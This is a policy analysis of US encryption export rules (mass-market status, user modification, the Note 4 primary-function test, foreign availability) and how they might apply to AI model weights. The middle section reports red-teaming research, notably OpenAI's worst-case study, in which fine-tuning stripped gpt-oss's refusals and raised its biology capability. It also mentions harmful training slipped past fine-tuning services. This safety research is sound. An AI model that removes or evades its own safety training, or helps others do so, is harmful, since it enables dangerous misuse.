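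The exporter does not need to test the appliance against the Note. Network equipment that uses keys longer than 80 bits and can encrypt at least 250 megabits per second of VPN traffic counts as network infrastructure, so the appliance stays under 5A002. The manufacturer must submit the questionnaire to BIS and report its sales twice a year. It can ship to customers in the favored countries as soon as it has filed. Thirty days after filing, it can also sell to private customers in other countries and to government bodies there that BIS considers less sensitive. Sales to other government customers in those countries require a license.

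If the engineers also change the encryption to suit a customer, the appliance falls under a stricter provision. Outside the favored countries, that provision covers only non-government customers. Setting up network addresses and user accounts would not normally put the appliance under this provision, because it does not change the encryption.

Suppose a slower model handles 100 megabits per second and uses the same encryption for every buyer, but the manufacturer's engineers still have to install it. It would not count as network infrastructure, but it would probably fail the third condition because buyers would depend on the supplier to install it. It would stay under 5A002, and the manufacturer could classify it without BIS, export it immediately and list it in the yearly report. If the manufacturer packaged the same model so that small offices could buy and install it themselves, it could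 become a mass-market item.

The limit of 250 megabits per second is a capability test in a rule that otherwise depends on how companies sell their products. BIS has to revise such limits as technology improves. In 2002, its example of low-end VPN equipment that could count as retail was limited to 10 megabits per second.

### How classification goes wrong

Individually negotiated prices can weaken a company's case for mass-market status, however many copies it sells, because they suggest that buyers aren't getting a standard product from stock. But the Note doesn't list such prices as a reason for refusal. An ordinary volume discount is weaker evidence against the company, since anyone who buys enough copies can get it.

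Restricted sale is a more direct problem, because a maker that sells only to police forces or to customers it has approved isn't offering the product to the public. All sellers have to refuse customers under sanctions, so that screening alone can't disqualify a product. The exporter needs to separate refusals that the law requires from the maker's own choice of customers.

The need for substantial support can disqualify a product even when its price and sales channel are suitable. A product advertised online at a fixed price still needs substantial support if every buyer must pay for an engineer's visit before the encryption works. An optional service contract seems less likely to disqualify a product, because the product works without it.

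Companies also mistakenly assume that a component's status applies to the whole product. An app doesn't become publicly available just because it uses an open-source library. A product's classification also doesn't always cover later versions. For products that need a BIS classification, a new cipher requires a new request, but routine patches and name changes do not. A longer key requires only a report to BIS before the company exports the upgraded version.

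### Retail sale and installation applied to weights

The Cryptography Note exempts only encryption products, so a developer can't use it to export model weights. But suppose a control list entry covered the weights of advanced AI models and came with the same exemption.

Weights that anyone can download would fit most of the first condition. The developer offers them to the public electronically, and "from stock" fits a downloadable file well, since every user gets an identical copy. A free release should pass despite the word "sold", because BIS's 2002 examples of mass-market encryption products included software that people could download for free.

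Most retail software has terms of use, such as a ban on copying, but still counts as sold without restriction. On this reading, a license that bans harmful uses or redistribution would not stop model weights from passing, because it limits only what people do with the file after they get it. The weights should fail if the developer must approve each request or accepts only university researchers, because those conditions restrict who can get the file.

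Other licenses fall in between, such as one that lets anyone download the weights but requires very large companies to ask for separate permission to use them. Nearly all of the public could still get and use the model, so it might pass under BIS's approach of weighing several factors, but it would fail a strict reading of "without restriction."

As with encryption, the same item could get different results depending on how its owner distributes it. Suppose a company licenses its weights to ten banks, negotiates each price and sends engineers to install them. The weights fail both the retail-sale and installation conditions. The same file could pass both if the company posted it on a public website with instructions, although the model's capabilities would be unchanged. Under the equivalence clause of 2000, the banks' weights would also have counted as retail once the public could download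 a comparable model that officials had already classified, even if the company didn't change how it sold them.

The installation condition fits weights less well. To run the model, a user also needs suitable software and a computer with enough memory. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits reduces this to 50 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Many home computers can't hold even the smaller version in working memory, so the user may have to buy special hardware or rent it from a cloud company.

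Read literally, the installation condition concerns only help from the supplier, and a user who rents a large computer may need none from the model's developer. A model that only a few thousand organizations can afford to run could therefore meet the condition as easily as one that runs on a phone. BIS could distinguish the two using its other factors, since the larger model requires more skill and has a different typical customer. But BIS accepts some encryption products as mass-market even though only businesses buy them, so these factors might not exclude the larger model.

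BIS handles large encryption equipment through separate limits, such as the one on VPN traffic. An exemption for weights could have a similar limit based on a model's size or training compute. Officials would then need a capability test to decide which models could use the availability test, which would make the exemption less simple.

Fine-tuning complicates the condition that users can't easily change the product. The retail-sale condition is also hard to apply before a model's release, because nobody outside the company has the weights yet. The 2002 retail criteria handled this for encryption by including products that a company "will" sell in large volume. If a rule for weights did the same, a developer could qualify for the exemption by planning to publish them.

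Under today's procedure for most mass-market encryption, the developer could also make that classification itself and post the weights the same day. Officials might not learn of the decision until the weights were public. The 2002 procedure would have given them up to 30 days to examine the model before its release to most of the world.

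## Whether the user can change the item

The Cryptography Note exempts a product only if users cannot easily change its cryptography. The Note gives no reason for this condition, but one may be that officials reviewed a single version of each product, and their judgment was useful only if buyers could not change that version.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) required companies requesting a review to explain how they had kept users from modifying the cipher, the product's key management, or the range of possible keys. For compiled programs, they also had to describe their protections against decompilation, which turns a finished program back into readable code. After the review, a company could export new releases without another review if those releases did not change or strengthen the encryption.

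Canada applies the same Note in a way that fits this explanation. Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* treats a consumer product as eligible once the design of its cryptography is final, even if the product is not yet on sale.

BXA may also have wanted to stop users from lengthening a product's keys past the 64-bit limit that applied at the time. But that can't be the whole reason, because *Category 5*, a later text of the US control list, kept the condition after the limit was removed.

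The NSA's interest in foreign communications may explain why the condition survived, though BXA did not give this as its reason. BXA's review also covered how a product compressed data before encrypting it and how it packaged the data afterward. These details could help an agency recognize the product's traffic, but they would be out of date once users installed a different cipher.

### What counts as an easy change

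British and Canadian officials have published more detail than BIS on what "easily" means. *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), guidance from the UK export licensing authority, accepts a product that lets users turn encryption on or off, or choose from a preset list of ciphers and key sizes. A product normally fails if users can edit, add or remove ciphers, or pass the encryption work to an outside device.

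Canada also accepts an on/off switch, but its guidance seems stricter about settings menus. A product normally does not qualify there if the user can adjust the cipher through a graphical interface. Both countries say source code is unlikely to qualify, because users can easily change it.

Neither country specifies how many hours or dollars it must take to change an item. A skilled programmer can sometimes alter a compiled program without its source code, yet compiled programs routinely qualify. BXA's question about decompilation also makes most sense as a question about effort, since protections against decompilation slow an expert down without making changes impossible. The condition has therefore never required that an item be impossible to change.

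Failing the condition does not stop a US company from exporting, but BIS then requires a classification request and sales reports twice a year.

### Open cryptographic interfaces

BIS has a stricter rule for products with an *open cryptographic interface*, which lets a customer insert cryptography without the manufacturer's help. An email program might accept an add-on cipher, for example. A government review of the program as sold would not cover a strong foreign cipher that the customer added later.

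BXA's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) confirms that this is what the industry called "crypto-with-a-hole". It also explains that a manufacturer could close the hole by making the program accept only add-ons that carried the manufacturer's digital signature, or by building the cipher permanently into the program. An interface that offered a fixed set of ciphers did not count as open.

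In January 2000, BXA excluded products with open interfaces from License Exception ENC unless the customer was a foreign subsidiary of a US company. Under the same rule, a company could sell a reviewed retail program with a built-in 128-bit cipher to almost anyone abroad, but it needed a license to sell a similar program that let customers add their own cipher.

BXA loosened this in October with a Federal Register rule that made open-interface products as easy to export to the EU and eight other countries as most other encryption. Most exports elsewhere still required a license, and BIS keeps a similar geographic limit today.

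The October rule also let US companies help foreign developers connect their own ciphers to American products, for instance by signing the foreign code. BXA did not review the foreign cipher. The US company only had to report the foreign manufacturer's name and address and describe its product in general terms.

A foreign cipher could be equally strong whether it was added through an open slot or with the manufacturer's signature. But a signature required the cooperation of a known company, which could refuse or tell the government.

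Open weights are like a product with an open interface in that people who download them can fine-tune them without asking anyone. A company that sells a fine-tuning service for its closed model can inspect a customer's training examples and refuse the customer, although researchers have got harmful training past such services.

### Source code and toolkits

Source code and toolkits fit the condition badly because buyers use them to build something else, so officials have no single finished version to review. BXA therefore wrote separate terms for them in January 2000. After a review, a company could export private source code or a general-purpose toolkit to private customers. It then had to report which foreign manufacturers were using the code or toolkit in products for sale, and what those products were, but BXA did not review them. From October, companies could export most private source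 code to private customers as soon as they had requested a classification.

Public source code is the easiest kind of encryption to change, but exporters still only had to notify BXA, and the restriction on open interfaces did not apply to it. The *Bernstein* litigation is the most likely reason.

A government that wanted to exempt open weights could copy this route instead of the Cryptography Note. The exemption would then have no condition about user changes, but the government would not judge the model before release. It would receive only a notice that someone had posted the weights.

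### Three ways to change a model

The condition covers only a product's cryptography, so an email program can meet it even if users can rearrange the menus. A version for weights would also have to name the functions it covered, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its own records, that would not necessarily count as a change, even though it would alter many of the weights.

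In fine-tuning, software scores the model's answers or compares them with the answers the user wants, then adjusts the weights. The user does not need to know what each weight does. This makes a model easier to change than a compiled program, in which a programmer has to find and rewrite the right instructions.

A user might fine-tune a model for three purposes that matter to a reviewer:

- **Removing refusals.** Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This training affects how the model responds but can leave most of its knowledge in place, so the user only has to train it to comply.
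- **Restoring filtered knowledge.** A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The user then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.
- **Adding new capability.** The user trains the model to do something it could not do well before, such as using software tools for a specialized task. This can take expert data and a lot of computing.

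Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. The hospital in the example might therefore unintentionally end up with a model that refuses less.

The framework also points out that one person can alter a model and pass the result on to many others, which complicates the word "user" in the condition. The British guidance on installing encryption products describes the user as an ordinary member of the public without specialist skills. Such a person can download a version of a model that somebody else has altered, and for many open models these versions are already public. The relevant effort is then that of finding the altered copy, although open weights might seem to qualify on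 the British definition because few ordinary people could fine-tune a large model themselves.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that a developer learns too little from measuring how often a released model refuses harmful requests, because attackers can alter the model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

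Removing the refusals was easy. After another round of training that rewarded the model for complying, it refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers did not report the cost of this step alone, but they describe it as needing only mild adjustment. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that a few dozen examples can be enough.

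The researchers tried to make the model more capable in biology by training it on specialist material and improving its use of a web browser. They tested it on four internal benchmarks, mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the human experts on that test but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

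OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four benchmarks and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

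For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on hacking competition problems. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below its High threshold in that field too.

The biology result left less room for error. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so a model similar to o3 was not far below the threshold.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models that anyone could already download. The altered version was generally the most capable in biology. On the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. But on most of the internal biology benchmarks, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's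 decision to publish the weights.

This comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. Their worst-case estimate could still be too low, because OpenAI was testing its own model with the methods it had in 2025, and later attackers may find better ones. The biology benchmarks measure knowledge and problem-solving on a computer, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

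The study is less informative about filtering training data. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Once they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology.

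Halving the data therefore seems to have made little difference. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues add, attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data. But a model can still learn a great deal from half of the material, so the result does not show how well a model would resist attack if its developer had removed nearly all the dangerous material.

Developers can also try *tamper-resistant training*, which aims to make later fine-tuning fail or require more resources. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive. If this worked reliably, it would suit an export rule well, because every copy of the file would include the safeguard. A reviewer would still need to test it against kinds of fine-tuning the developer had not simulated. Wallace and colleagues cite many studies in which people disabled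 refusals by several methods, so resistance to one method is weak evidence of resistance to the rest.

### The strict reading

On a strict reading, no open-weight model could meet the condition, because anyone with the file can change its weights using the same general methods that developers use. Weights would then be treated like source code, which British and Canadian officials normally exclude without measuring how hard a particular program is to edit.

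This reading would be easy to apply, and officials would not have to predict what attackers could do. A company might still qualify by selling weights inside a locked device that ran only software the company had signed. This would copy the closed interface of 2000 and would work only while nobody could extract the weights.

The drawback of the strict reading is that the exemption would exclude the most widely available models. A government that adopted it would in effect be deciding that open release never justifies an exemption under a rule like the Note, which it could do more directly by leaving the exemption out.

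The strict reading also leaves out the effect of a change. If a model remains harmless after the best attempt to make it dangerous, users' ability to alter it gives officials little reason to control it.

### Turning "easily" into a cost

A more lenient reading would keep the word "easily" and define it by cost. The reviewer would estimate the least it would cost someone to make the model do what the control is meant to prevent. The model would meet the condition if that cost were above a set limit.

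The reviewer would first have to define the forbidden result, for example as a score on a biology test above which the government would require a license. Almost every open model, including gpt-oss, would fail if the forbidden result were "the model no longer refuses." Under a score limit, gpt-oss might pass even after losing its refusals, because OpenAI's researchers could not make it clearly more capable than o3.

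The limit would also have to specify the attacker's skill, data and equipment. A team with a leading developer's training software can do more with $1 million than most people could. Testers should probably have that software, since some attackers are well equipped and the cost estimate should be based on the best methods available.

Suppose a government sets the limit at $1 million. Testers remove a model's refusals for $500, and it then scores above the permitted level in biology. The model fails because only its refusals had kept its score down. Suppose instead that the developer had filtered the training data so thoroughly that the model scored below the permitted level even without refusals. The model would still fail if the testers could restore the missing knowledge for $300,000, but it would pass if the cheapest successful attempt cost $4 million.

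A limit of this kind should not depend on what an ordinary user can afford, because once one person pays for the change, everyone else can copy the result. The $1 million in the example would have to exceed what anyone likely to share an altered model would spend, and officials would have little evidence for choosing that figure.

The cost of altering a model will probably also fall as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. If it halved every year, a change that cost $4 million at release would cost $125,000 five years later. To stay above $1 million for five years, the change would have to cost $32 million at the start. Blaze and colleagues made a similar allowance for ciphers by adding extra bits. Officials could tighten the limit for new models, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

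Computation would be easier to measure than dollars, and the January 2025 rule on weights used a computation limit for models derived from open ones. But measuring only computation leaves out the cost of expert data, which may be the hardest part of restoring knowledge or adding a skill.

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework notes that people need substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune the largest open models, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A test based on cost alone could therefore favor a bigger model because it was expensive to alter, even if the altered version would be more dangerous. The reviewer could reduce this problem by testing the model before any fine-tuning and failing it if its capabilities already exceed the permitted level.

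One successful attempt under the limit is enough to show that a model is easy to change, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers missed a better method. Developers also have a reason not to look too hard for one. The government could ask an independent team to repeat the test before release, but that team would need the weights, the developer's help and a budget close to the limit.

### Reviewing the worst version

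A reasonable reply is that officials could instead review the most dangerous version of the model that a user could realistically make. The condition exists because reviewing one version reveals little about the others, but a judgment about the most dangerous version would cover the less dangerous ones too. The government would then no longer need to require that users cannot change the model.

BXA did something loosely similar when it let companies lengthen a reviewed product's keys, a change whose effect it could predict, without another review.

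BXA did not take this approach with open interfaces, and it would have learned little from a worst-case review of them. A customer could insert the strongest available cipher into any product with a suitable slot, so in the worst case any two such email programs would have been about equally secure. A worst-case review is more informative for model weights, because what an attacker can achieve with a given budget depends heavily on the model they start from.

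Requiring a worst-case test would also rule out the same-day self-classification that most mass-market encryption gets. A developer of open weights would have to finish the test before publishing, and officials would need time to check it. A large company could pay for the test, but a university group might not be able to afford a realistic attack on its own model. The government would then have to pay for the test or exempt models that were clearly too weak to matter.

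Officials would also need a margin of safety, since attackers will have methods that the testers did not. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still restrict access after release. For open weights, officials might require the altered model to score well below the level that would otherwise require a license.

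Such a review would be a capability test, since its result would depend on what the model can be made to do. A model that passed could be safe to exempt even if only a few customers had the weights. If a model failed, wide distribution would increase the danger, whereas under the Cryptography Note wide distribution counts in favor of exemption.

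## What the item is mainly for

A refrigerator that reports faults to its manufacturer over an encrypted connection may use the same cipher as a messaging app. As cryptography spread into household appliances, factory robots and fire alarms, export controls on items that use encryption came to cover these products too, even though their main purpose is not to keep communications secret. The mass-market criteria were a poor remedy because they applied only to products on general sale, so a robot built to order for one factory did not qualify. Even products that did qualify remained in the encryption category, under a less restrictive entry.

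Manufacturers could not avoid the encryption rules by relying on someone else's software for encryption. *Identifying Encryption Items*, an archived guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that BIS counts encryption that an operating system or outside library performs for a product. BIS also counts encryption that a product contains but never uses.

On October 3, 2008, *Encryption Simplification* (2008), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exempted products with "ancillary cryptography" from review and reporting but kept them in the encryption category. In December 2009, the Wassenaar members agreed to remove such products from the category. BIS made this change on June 25, 2010, in the same rule that let companies classify most mass-market products themselves.

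### Note 4

The new provision, Note 4 to Category 5, Part 2, released an item from the encryption category on three conditions:

1. Its primary function, or set of functions, was not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information.
2. Its cryptography did nothing except support that primary function.
3. The exporter would give officials the details they needed to check the first two conditions.

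BIS's June 2010 rule defined the primary function as "the obvious, or main, purpose of the item", which "is not there to support other functions". For example, a vending machine may send encrypted messages when it runs out of soda, but those messages support its main purpose of selling soda.

The products no longer covered by the encryption controls included games, printers, household appliances, industrial robots, drafting software, and tools for weather monitoring and opinion polling. Scientific simulation software was also removed, unless it simulated computing, networks or codebreaking. Video players and medical records systems receive or store information, so BIS had to write exceptions for entertainment and medical records to remove them from the controls.

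BIS explained that it had found no national security concern in these products' encryption. Neither key length nor the number of buyers mattered, so a company could export a robot with 256-bit keys and a single customer as easily as a games console that sold in the millions.

An item that left the encryption category could still fall under another entry. For example, BIS told exporters to check a camera against the entries for sensors and a chemical analysis program against the entries for materials processing. A refrigerator matches no entry, so it became EAR99.

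### The wording now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) deleted Note 4 and wrote the same idea into entry 5A002. The entry now lists the functions that bring an item under control, whereas Note 4 described the items that were excluded. The current control list on eCFR keeps this structure.

| Function that kept an item in under Note 4 | Where the current list covers it |
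|---|---|
| Information security | 5A002.a.1 |
| Networking; sending and receiving information | 5A002.a.2 |
| Computing; storing information | 5A002.a.3, which also names information processing |
| (Encryption that supported a secondary function) | 5A002.a.4, in some cases |

BIS's website describes this as a change of form that did not alter the scope of Note 4, but the 2017 rule mentions one difference, in a.4. A car with a built-in mobile phone, for example, would seem to fail the second condition of Note 4, because the phone's encryption protects calls and has nothing to do with driving. Under a.4, however, the car stays in the category only if the phone would fall under one of the strict entries when classified alone, so a car with a mass-market phone falls outside the category.

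In Export Law Blog's *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (2017), the export lawyer Clif Burns doubts that a.4 catches much. As an example of something it would catch, he suggests the shoe phone of the television spy Maxwell Smart. The shoe is for walking, but he assumes the phone inside would use non-standard cryptography.

The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to read "processing" in a.3 narrowly. Taken literally, the word could cover nearly all software, but the bureau's current guidance, *5A002 a.1-a.5*, puts economic forecasting tools and supply-chain software outside the entry, although they do little except process information. A computer is covered when people can use it for many things, so a general-purpose laptop comes under a.3, but a child's laptop that connects only to one site for reading lessons does not.

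### Two messaging apps

The guidance gives two phone apps as examples of how much an item's purpose matters. One is for chatting with anyone, and the other lets a local repair shop and its customers exchange secure messages about their cars. Suppose both encrypt messages with the same 256-bit cipher.

The exporter first checks whether the encryption serves a purpose the rules cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality* excludes uses such as password checks and copy protection. Both apps use encryption to keep conversations secret, so the exporter next applies the function test to them.

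The chat app is mainly for carrying messages, so it is a digital communication system under a.2. It stays in the encryption category even if it qualifies as a mass-market product.

The repair app also carries messages, but its main purpose is vehicle repair, so BIS places it outside a.1 to a.3. Its encryption supports that main purpose, so a.4 doesn't apply either. The app is therefore outside the category, and it is EAR99 if no other entry describes it. This would be true even if one garage had commissioned the app and nobody else could get a copy.

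BIS classifies the app by what its developer designed it to do, and accepts that a mechanic and a customer could type anything into the message box and use the app for something else. The risk is presumably low, since an app that connects one garage to its customers is poorly suited to running a secret network.

### The purpose of a general-purpose model

If the control list had an entry for the weights of advanced models, with an exclusion copied from Note 4, the exclusion would list functions of concern, such as designing pathogens or finding exploitable flaws in software, and exempt models whose primary function was something else. Officials would then have to decide the primary function of a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions.

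They might conclude that the model has no primary function, because none of these tasks exists to support the others. A positive list like a.1 to a.3 covers an item only if it has a listed function, so the model would not be controlled. Under the wording of Note 4, the developer would have to show that the dangerous skill only supported the model's primary function. A developer can't show this for a model that has no primary function, so the model would remain controlled. BIS could swap one wording for the other with little effect on encryption products, but the choice could decide whether general-purpose models are controlled.

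Another answer is that the model's function is information processing. This fits BIS's practice best, because BIS treats general-purpose computing as the purpose of a laptop, whether its owner writes novels or does accounts on it. A model that responds to almost any written request is much more like the laptop than the vending machine.

If information processing were on the list of functions that keep an item controlled, though, every general-purpose model would stay controlled, including models too weak to help anyone do harm. The government would need a capability threshold to exempt those models, as the 56-bit limit does for weak ciphers. Above that threshold, the function test would only separate general-purpose models from specialized ones.

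Officials could also look at the product someone builds with the model. An airline's booking assistant is for booking flights, but that doesn't settle what the weights are for, since another company could put the same file into a tutoring app or a tool for writing malware. BIS gives cryptographic libraries as an example of items whose primary function is information security, regardless of what developers build with them.

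### Narrow models

The function test is easy to apply to specialized models. If a company trains a model only to design proteins, or only to find vulnerabilities in computer networks, anyone could state what the model is for.

If the vulnerability finder and the protein model both came with software that encrypted users' data, the existing encryption rules would treat them differently. BIS counts network vulnerability testing as information security, so the vulnerability finder would come under a.1. The protein model would probably be excluded from the encryption category, like other scientific tools. An exclusion written for weights would need its own list of functions that keep a model controlled, and if the list included biological design, the protein model would stay controlled.

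A narrow purpose helps the refrigerator and the repair app because their purposes are harmless, but it can count against a model, whose purpose may be what worries the government. The test also can't distinguish a model for designing medicines from one for designing toxins if officials describe both as protein design.

The worst result would come from controlling specialized models while holding that general-purpose models have no primary function. A modest protein model would then need a license, while a general-purpose model that did the same work better would not. General-purpose models can be strong in biology, as an altered version of gpt-oss was on one of OpenAI's tests.

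The function test would be most useful for specialized models with harmless purposes. A control based only on training computation might cover a very large weather-forecasting model, much as the old encryption controls covered refrigerators. A function exclusion could exempt the model without an expensive study of how people might misuse it. Officials would still have to check that it was not a general-purpose model labeled as a weather model.

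### Whether a dangerous skill can be separated

Note 4 required the cryptography to be limited to supporting the item's primary function, but it had no condition about how hard the cryptography was to extract. The text therefore supports only half of the explanation that encryption in a refrigerator is harmless because it serves the refrigerator and a user can't easily extract it for anything else.

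The exemption hardly needed a safeguard against people extracting encryption from a product. A programmer might be able to copy a standard cipher library out of an appliance, but would have no reason to when the same library was free online. BIS also warns in its archived guide that the encryption components, source code and technology used to make a released product may still be controlled.

Some narrower provisions do deal with reuse. The current list on eCFR releases certain smart cards from control only if nobody can reprogram them for another use. It also releases network-connected devices for everyday civil purposes, but only if their cryptography follows published or commercial standards and users cannot easily change it.

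A dangerous skill in a general-purpose model doesn't meet even the condition Note 4 did impose. The owner of a vending machine can't use it to encrypt a letter, whereas the user of a general-purpose model can ask about a pathogen in the same way as about a recipe, without extracting anything. The model may refuse, but someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Officials also couldn't judge the skill on its own, as a.4 lets them do with the phone in the car, or copy the list's treatment of general-purpose computers, which releases a computer if, for example, its encryption follows published standards and is built into a mass-market processor. No part of a weights file holds only the virology, and much of what a model would need to help with a weapon is ordinary biology that a medical student also wants. OpenAI's partial filtering of the biology data for gpt-oss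 seems to have made little difference.

A developer might one day remove a skill from a model completely, or restrict it to an approved task. A rule like Note 4 could then make sense for general-purpose models, but officials would need a capability test to know whether the developer had succeeded.

### Classifying the product and leaving the weights alone

A defender of the function test can reply that the government should classify the tutoring service or the booking assistant rather than the weights, just as Note 4 required judging the purpose of the refrigerator rather than the cipher. The company that builds a product has decided who may use it, what it will answer and which tools it can operate, so officials have something definite to judge. BIS already accepts that similar technology can be classified differently in different products. A general Wi-Fi chip stays in the encryption category,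 while a chip that connects securely only to certain utility-meter readers can leave it.

This is a good reply for products whose weights stay on the company's own servers. Customers of a tutoring service get tutoring, and the company can maintain the limits that justified the classification.

The case for exempting a product based on its main purpose is much weaker when model weights travel with the product. Suppose a company sells an offline tutoring app with a powerful general-purpose model stored inside it. Because the model supports the app's main purpose, teaching, a rule copied from Note 4 would exempt the app. A buyer could then copy out the weights and use them for anything. Unlike a cipher taken out of a refrigerator, which gives the buyer nothing new, the extracted weights are the whole model. A developer that couldn't get an export license for its weights could therefore export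 them inside a tutoring app.

A product rule for AI would therefore have to require that users can't extract the weights, a condition Note 4 didn't need. A locked device might meet that requirement, but an ordinary download would not.

The encryption precedent also gives less support for leaving the weights uncontrolled than the reply suggests. BIS released the finished product from the encryption controls but kept classifying its parts, and for an AI product the weights are the part that matters. When a developer publishes only the weights, there is no finished product to classify. Other people will build products from them later, perhaps in another country, after the weights have been exported.

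## How much is already available abroad

Exporters often argue against a control on the grounds that foreign buyers can get the same product elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 established a formal US procedure for testing this objection, but President Clinton removed commercial encryption from that procedure in 1996. The mass-market exemption therefore shows how to classify an item by how its maker sells it, but it is a poor guide to what should happen when a foreign company offers an equal product.

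### The legal test

The procedure is still in the regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It applies only to items that BIS controls for national security reasons. An exporter can ask BIS at any time to remove a control, or can contest the denial of a particular license within 90 days. The evidence has to meet four criteria:

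1. The item is "available-in-fact" to the country in question, which either makes it or can get it from a third country.
2. The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
3. There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For a list of "controlled countries" that includes Russia and China, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
4. The item is of comparable quality. It must fit the description in the control list and resemble the US item in function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

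The exporter must supply enough evidence to justify an assessment. BIS then looks for more, including from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. Useful evidence includes catalogs, sales receipts, eyewitness accounts and a sample of the foreign item. BIS makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. If an exporter requested the assessment, the decision comes within four months of its start.

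If the Secretary finds that all four criteria are met, the national security control is lifted for the countries concerned. It is also lifted for similar items that perform less well. An exporter who contested a license denial receives the license, but only for the quantities and countries in the application, and only if officials have no foreign policy reason to refuse it.

The President can override the finding for six months and extend the override by up to twelve more. During that time, the government must negotiate with the foreign suppliers' countries to try to stop the supply. If the negotiations fail, BIS must remove the license requirement. Nobody can appeal the override.

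Exporters seem to use the procedure very little. In its estimate of the paperwork burden, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected only two submissions, each taking 255 hours to prepare. BIS's list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

### The exception for encryption

While the State Department licensed encryption, proving that a foreign equivalent existed gave an exporter no legal right. The Congressional Research Service notes that the arms-export law did not require officials to consider foreign availability. The Commerce Department did have to consider it for items on its own list, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the encryption study Congress had requested. Courts could also review Commerce's licensing decisions. Moving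 commercial encryption to Commerce would have given exporters both advantages.

Clinton prevented this in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, signed on November 15, 1996. He determined that encryption exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He also determined that the government could not disclose the facts about foreign availability, or let courts review them, without exposing classified information. For both reasons, he made the Act's foreign-availability provisions inapplicable to encryption products moved from the munitions list. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign availability when deciding whether to grant a license or remove controls, but did not have to act on it.

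An exporter could therefore prove that a German company sold an equally strong program and still have no claim to a license. BIS's current regulation keeps the exclusion. The government relaxed export controls on retail encryption as a matter of policy, without any finding under the foreign-availability procedure.

Clinton's first determination is defensible. A control can reduce the use of encryption even when foreign equivalents exist, if most people use whatever comes with their American software. The secrecy argument is also plausible, since an honest comparison of foreign products might reveal which ones the NSA could break. But secrecy also prevented anyone outside the government from checking whether the first determination was true.

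### Counting foreign encryption products

The company Trusted Information Systems began surveying foreign encryption products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, raised the count to 805, from 35 countries. They posted a call for information on mailing lists, looked through trade publications and searched the web. At least 167 of the products used ciphers that allowed keys longer than the 56 bits of DES.

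Americans for Computer Privacy, a campaign group opposed to encryption controls, paid for part of this research, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security software company. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the researchers' judgments of quality, but less so about their count, which can be checked against the list of products in an appendix.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, long after the controls had loosened. The policy question was now whether governments should require backdoors, which would let officials read encrypted data. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter helped collect about 600 products, and the researchers found more in app stores and online lists. Of the 865 products in the final list, 546 came from outside the United States, and about 44 percent of the foreign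 products were free.

The fall from 805 to 546 does not show that foreign supply shrank, because both surveys were incomplete and Schneier and colleagues were still adding products when they published. They attribute the lower number to a more international software market, in which people can download products from anywhere. Hardly any of the 1999 products appeared on the new list.

The 1999 survey shows that a determined buyer had plenty of foreign encryption products to try. Schneier and colleagues also write that it showed export controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. The survey can't support that claim, because it counted products while the controls were in force, and nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

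### Quality and real use

A listed product could still be weak. NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign programs for a joint market study that the Commerce Department and the NSA finished in 1995. According to a Commerce press release reproduced in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48*, some of the programs were less secure than advertised, and customers could not judge a product's actual strength, so they sometimes chose a foreign product over an American one that only looked weaker.

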